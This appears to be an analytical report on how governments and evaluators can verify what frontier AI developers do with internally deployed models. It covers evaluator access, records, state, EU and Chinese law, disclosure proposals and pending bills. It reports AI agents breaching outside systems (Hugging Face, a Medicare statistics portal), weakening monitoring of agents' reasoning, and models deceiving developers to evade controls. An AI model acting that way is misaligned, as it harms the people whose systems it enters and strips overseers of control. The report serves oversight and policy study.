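Evaluators learn where to look partly by talking to staff, and a worried employee can also go directly to a regulator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of leading models may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. The act does not give the same protection to disclosures made to a private evaluator such as METR.

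Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that but did not publicly specify what they had done.

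The researchers disagree. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

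Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and documents. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three, its remaining staff may now be unsure how much they can safely tell an evaluator. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

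OpenAI's November terms do little to reassure a nervous employee. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

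A confirmation rule can prevent an evaluator from publishing a misunderstanding or a rumour. But an employee can't confidentially report misconduct by managers to Apollo if Apollo has to tell the company first. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator could also protect sources by meeting with all relevant staff for the same length of time, as Baker and colleagues suggested for treaties.

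### Reading the company's own records

Unlike a power sensor or network tap, an embedded evaluator can ask why something happened. For example, if an evaluator had been able to read OpenAI's early alerts before the Hugging Face breach and question both the staff who saw them and the leaders responsible for incidents, the evaluator might have noticed that neither group had all the information.

But the evaluator usually works from records that the company provides. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the breach. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, The Indian Express reports. The gaps may not have been deliberate. If they had been less obvious, the investigators might not have known to ask for the missing transcripts.

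The investigators praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI had redacted non-public information. They also said that in some decisions about the text they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

The amount of material was another problem. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

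More time would help, but people could still read only a small part of the records. Six evaluators who each read 50 transcripts a day would read 25,500 in 85 working days, or about four months. If they chose the transcripts at random and recognised every problem, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case of a behaviour that occurred in one transcript in 8,500. They would probably miss a single episode among millions of transcripts unless an alert or an employee directed them to it.

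The records may also be incomplete, since outside testing has found weaknesses in at least one company's internal monitoring, according to METR.

The evaluations in the table don't include counting the company's chips or checking that its job schedules account for all of them, so they don't test whether a declaration is complete. Broader access would help, because an evaluator who could see what employees see in the cluster software might notice a job that nobody had mentioned. But a secret project could run on a separate system.

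An evaluator could test the records more effectively with evidence from outside the company, such as by comparing the transcripts with hashes from a network tap. If readings from an independent power meter didn't match the company's account, the evaluator could ask the staff why.

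## Reporting duties and legal powers to inspect

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company at its invitation, and the company can narrow or end their access. Governments can use three legal instruments to require information that a company would prefer to keep private. A duty to report requires the company to send officials its own account of its work. A duty to be audited requires it to open its records to an outside examiner, who writes a separate account. A power to demand documents or access lets a regulator choose what to see.

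### Testing a report against evidence

Suppose a company reports that its staff review 90 per cent of the changes AI agents make to its training software. A government that only receives the report can compare the figure with last quarter's, but has no evidence to check either figure. An auditor could pick 100 changes at random and look for evidence that someone reviewed each one. If the true share was 60 per cent, the auditor would find about 60 reviewed changes instead of 90. A regulator with the power to demand documents could run the same test and choose the week and the project without warning the company.

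The report is still useful because it commits the company to a statement that later evidence can contradict. But if reporting is the only duty, that evidence has to come from another source, such as a victim's logs or a worried employee.

When one company controls the chips, the cloud and the deployment, it both writes the report and runs the systems that log the reviews. Few companies would forge thousands of review records to support one figure, but an auditor could catch one that did only with evidence from outside that company's systems.

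### The rules in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, all based on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The Illinois General Assembly's bill counts later fine-tuning towards this total as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which California defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

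The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and China's Interim Measures for generative AI services. The EU has approved a code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act.

| Rules | Trigger | Internal deployment | What the company reports, and how fast | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, or putting an AI system into service there | Probably covered, but open to dispute | A safety framework, a detailed report on each marketed model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
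| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Covered, mostly in confidential summaries | Summaries of internal-use risks every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | Nobody routinely | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
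| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Regular summaries; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | An outside auditor, once a year | As in New York | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Not covered | Security assessments and filings before launch, for some services | Regulators, who can inspect training data and algorithms | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | August 2023 |

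The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois will be the first state to require such a check. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and how well its internal controls work. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

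The auditor will see more than the state does, because the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to officials. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full version. The developer must keep the full report for years, however, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Another weakness is that the developer writes the framework, so an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises were modest.

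It is less clear whether any obligations besides the audits start in 2028. DLA Piper gives a later start date only for the audits, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as one of "certain obligations" that begin that year.

California passed two laws about AI audits in September 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. CIO Dive reports that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Developers might still volunteer for an audit, because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues them for harm. The laws could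 also make compulsory audits easier to introduce later by establishing who is qualified to carry them out.

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a developer's documentation on a general-purpose model and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to source code. It can fine a company that refuses. But neither article mentions counting chips or metering a data centre. It would be far easier for the Commission to examine a model it knew about than to establish that a company had declared every model it was running.

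Chinese regulators can look into how a company trained a model, but only if the company offers a service to the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says current Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab. China's latest AI safety framework recommends that developers validate safety during training, and it lists models deceiving evaluators or escaping test environments as risks, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

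The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 works out at about $2 million an hour, so a $1 million penalty would equal about half an hour of computing. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company might lose customers after a public finding. But the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from hiding a model. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, and would be $1.5 billion for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

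### Models that never reach the market

Many of these duties begin when a company releases a product. In a January 2026 paper on the EU, California and New York rules and a proposed federal law, Kwon and Casper trace this to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that a company develops something and then sells it. But an AI model can do important work for years without anyone selling it.

California and New York both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. Both states partly fill this gap with confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois has also exempted some of the information it collects from its freedom-of-information law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

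The New York and California laws also call for a developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". One company might count the employees who use the model, and another might measure how much of its code the model writes. A model with twenty users and permission to start training runs could count as extensively used by one measure but not the other. This ambiguity is less serious because the duty to send summaries doesn't depend on that word.

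The EU's rules can be read two ways, and Kwon and Casper argue that they cover most internal models. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. An internal coding agent would probably count as an AI system because it connects a model to tools and other software. Kwon and Casper add that the Act's exemption for scientific research should not protect a company that uses AI to develop commercial models faster.

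The same recital also supports the opposite reading, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an internal research assistant falls under this exclusion. The Commission could answer that a model which writes the training software for the next commercial product is essential to that product. That answer seems stronger for a model that does much of a company's AI research than for one that only summarises staff meetings. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries remain untested.

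The choice between these readings affects how much the Commission will learn. Under the code of practice, a developer writes a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive much less about internal-only systems, mainly the company's general description of its safety procedures. That is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if the law treats an internal model as marketed, the developer should presumably have to write the detailed report for it too.

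Even a strong power to demand information does little for a regulator that doesn't know what to ask for. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Kwon and Casper studied, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a model covered by the act. The act's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could violate the act with an internal system for years before anyone noticed, unless an employee spoke up.

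New York addresses part of the problem by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a covered model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. Officials will be able to see from the register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run internally.

Incident reports reveal some internal systems, but only after something goes wrong that meets the legal definition of an incident. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, nobody was hurt and the agent may not have deceived anyone, so California might not require a report of an identical breach. The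 state also accepts reports from the public, according to the Governor of California (2025), so a website owner who found an AI agent in its logs could alert the state without waiting for the developer.

### When the model changes every week

A launch is an obvious time for officials to check a model, but an internal model may never be launched. Staff can keep changing it while it is in use, and Kwon and Casper point out that it may move from experiment to everyday use without anyone making a decision that counts as deployment.

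Rules that require developers to report changes to a model generally let them decide which changes matter. California and New York require developers to explain in their safety frameworks when they consider a model modified enough to need a new disclosure. The EU's code requires an updated report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools, but the code relies on the developer to recognise that its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

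Suppose a company treats a change as material if it raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 5 points, and the model improves by 2 points a week. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, no update triggers a new assessment, even though the score rises by 26 points in 13 weeks. If it instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the model would pass the threshold in the third week. A regulator could require that method without deciding for itself what is material. The regulator would still depend on the company to run the test and report the score accurately.

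Fixed dates avoid some of this discretion, but important changes can happen between reports. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If a company began using such a model just after submitting a quarterly summary, the public would hear about it before the next summary was due. The summaries also omit the underlying test data and incident logs, so officials would struggle to work out when an ability first appeared.

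### What companies could disclose

The laws that require reports on internal use let developers decide much of what to include. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions about the models' abilities, uses and safeguards, and about the company's rules for staff. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's computing systems, even if customers can use it too. This is broader than a definition limited to models that only employees can reach, and it fits companies that give their best commercial models to their own researchers.

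They prioritize four disclosures that they expect to be useful without placing a heavy burden on companies. The table includes a fifth, lower-priority disclosure about computing, along with ways an auditor could test each one.

| Disclosure | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond | Pick past alerts and find out what staff did about them |
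| How the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones | Run the same tests on both |
| Which safeguards surround internal models | Try to defeat them |
| How much of the change to training software a human expert reviews, and how | Pick changes at random and look for evidence of review |
| What share of the company's internal inference runs on these models | Compare job records with the number of chips and the power they used |

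The computing figure would be particularly useful in a closed stack, because a chip count or an outside power meter could limit how far the company can understate its total. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors who learned of a sudden shift towards internal research might speed up their own research, so they suggest giving such figures to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but decided that this mattered less than what the models do. An inventory of deployments matters more than they allow when a verifier is checking whether a company has reported everything, because the verifier can't tell from full reports on three models that the company left out a fourth. Charnock and colleagues expect a company to draw up such an inventory when it starts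 reporting, so sending a copy to the regulator would add little work.

Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend that a company write a report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the model is safe to use. They also recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. Their format is meant to satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. To keep the work manageable, it concentrates on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. But a company could misjudge which model that is, for instance by overlooking an older one that has permission to change important systems.

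A developer could also understate the risks in its report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to detect this, but think developers have only a weak incentive to mislead because others can later use their written statements against them. This argument is reasonable when the facts are likely to emerge, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. It is less convincing for a model that never leaves the company's network, since evidence contradicting the report may never emerge.

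### Evidence the operator did not choose to hand over

Several other government measures from 2026 could make AI companies more open. A verifier would want to know whether any of them gives outsiders evidence that the operator did not choose to hand over.

No court can enforce the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 if a company stops cooperating. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI says that its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. But OpenAI negotiated what those assessors would see.

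The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and an official confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating several AI developers. Using that power would give at least one outsider evidence the companies had not volunteered. But the commission's investigations are normally confidential, so other verifiers may learn little unless it brings a case.

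California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also produce such evidence through discovery, the stage of a civil case in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state's claims rest on public nuisance and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta argues the Hugging Face breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Internal messages from the weeks before the attack could support or undermine that claim.

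Bonta also alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. OpenAI says its effort to deal with the problem has been extensive and transparent. Discovery could help settle this disagreement, but OpenAI can contest the state's demands and ask the court to keep trade secrets sealed. A settlement might end the case before much evidence becomes public. The suit also came four months after the breach, and a lawsuit about past harm is a poor way to find out what a company's models are doing now.

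The proposed FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Few other measures would cover a model that has never been released. But the secretary would first need evidence of the danger, so this power would depend heavily on what the audits and incident reports revealed.

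The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is adding audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override state laws only where they are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and government will be divided when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

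CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has offered lawmakers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer periodically. If an assessment found an imminent risk of certain disasters, the evaluators would have to notify the department within 72 hours of completing it, so the developer could not withhold the warning. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge to do so, and no other agency could suspend the model's internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

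A planned channel for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents would depend entirely on what each government chose to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it in September for incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. According to Axios, the US government announced four days after that report, following President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, that the two countries would have such a channel.

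A government running a secret military project would have little reason to announce its accidents, and the proposal Stanciuc describes includes no inspections. The channel could be more useful when one country already has evidence. If an AI agent attacked an American hospital and its logs pointed to a Chinese data centre, American officials could send the details to Beijing and ask for an explanation. Chinese officials might not have known about the attack, and the logs could help them find and stop the agent.
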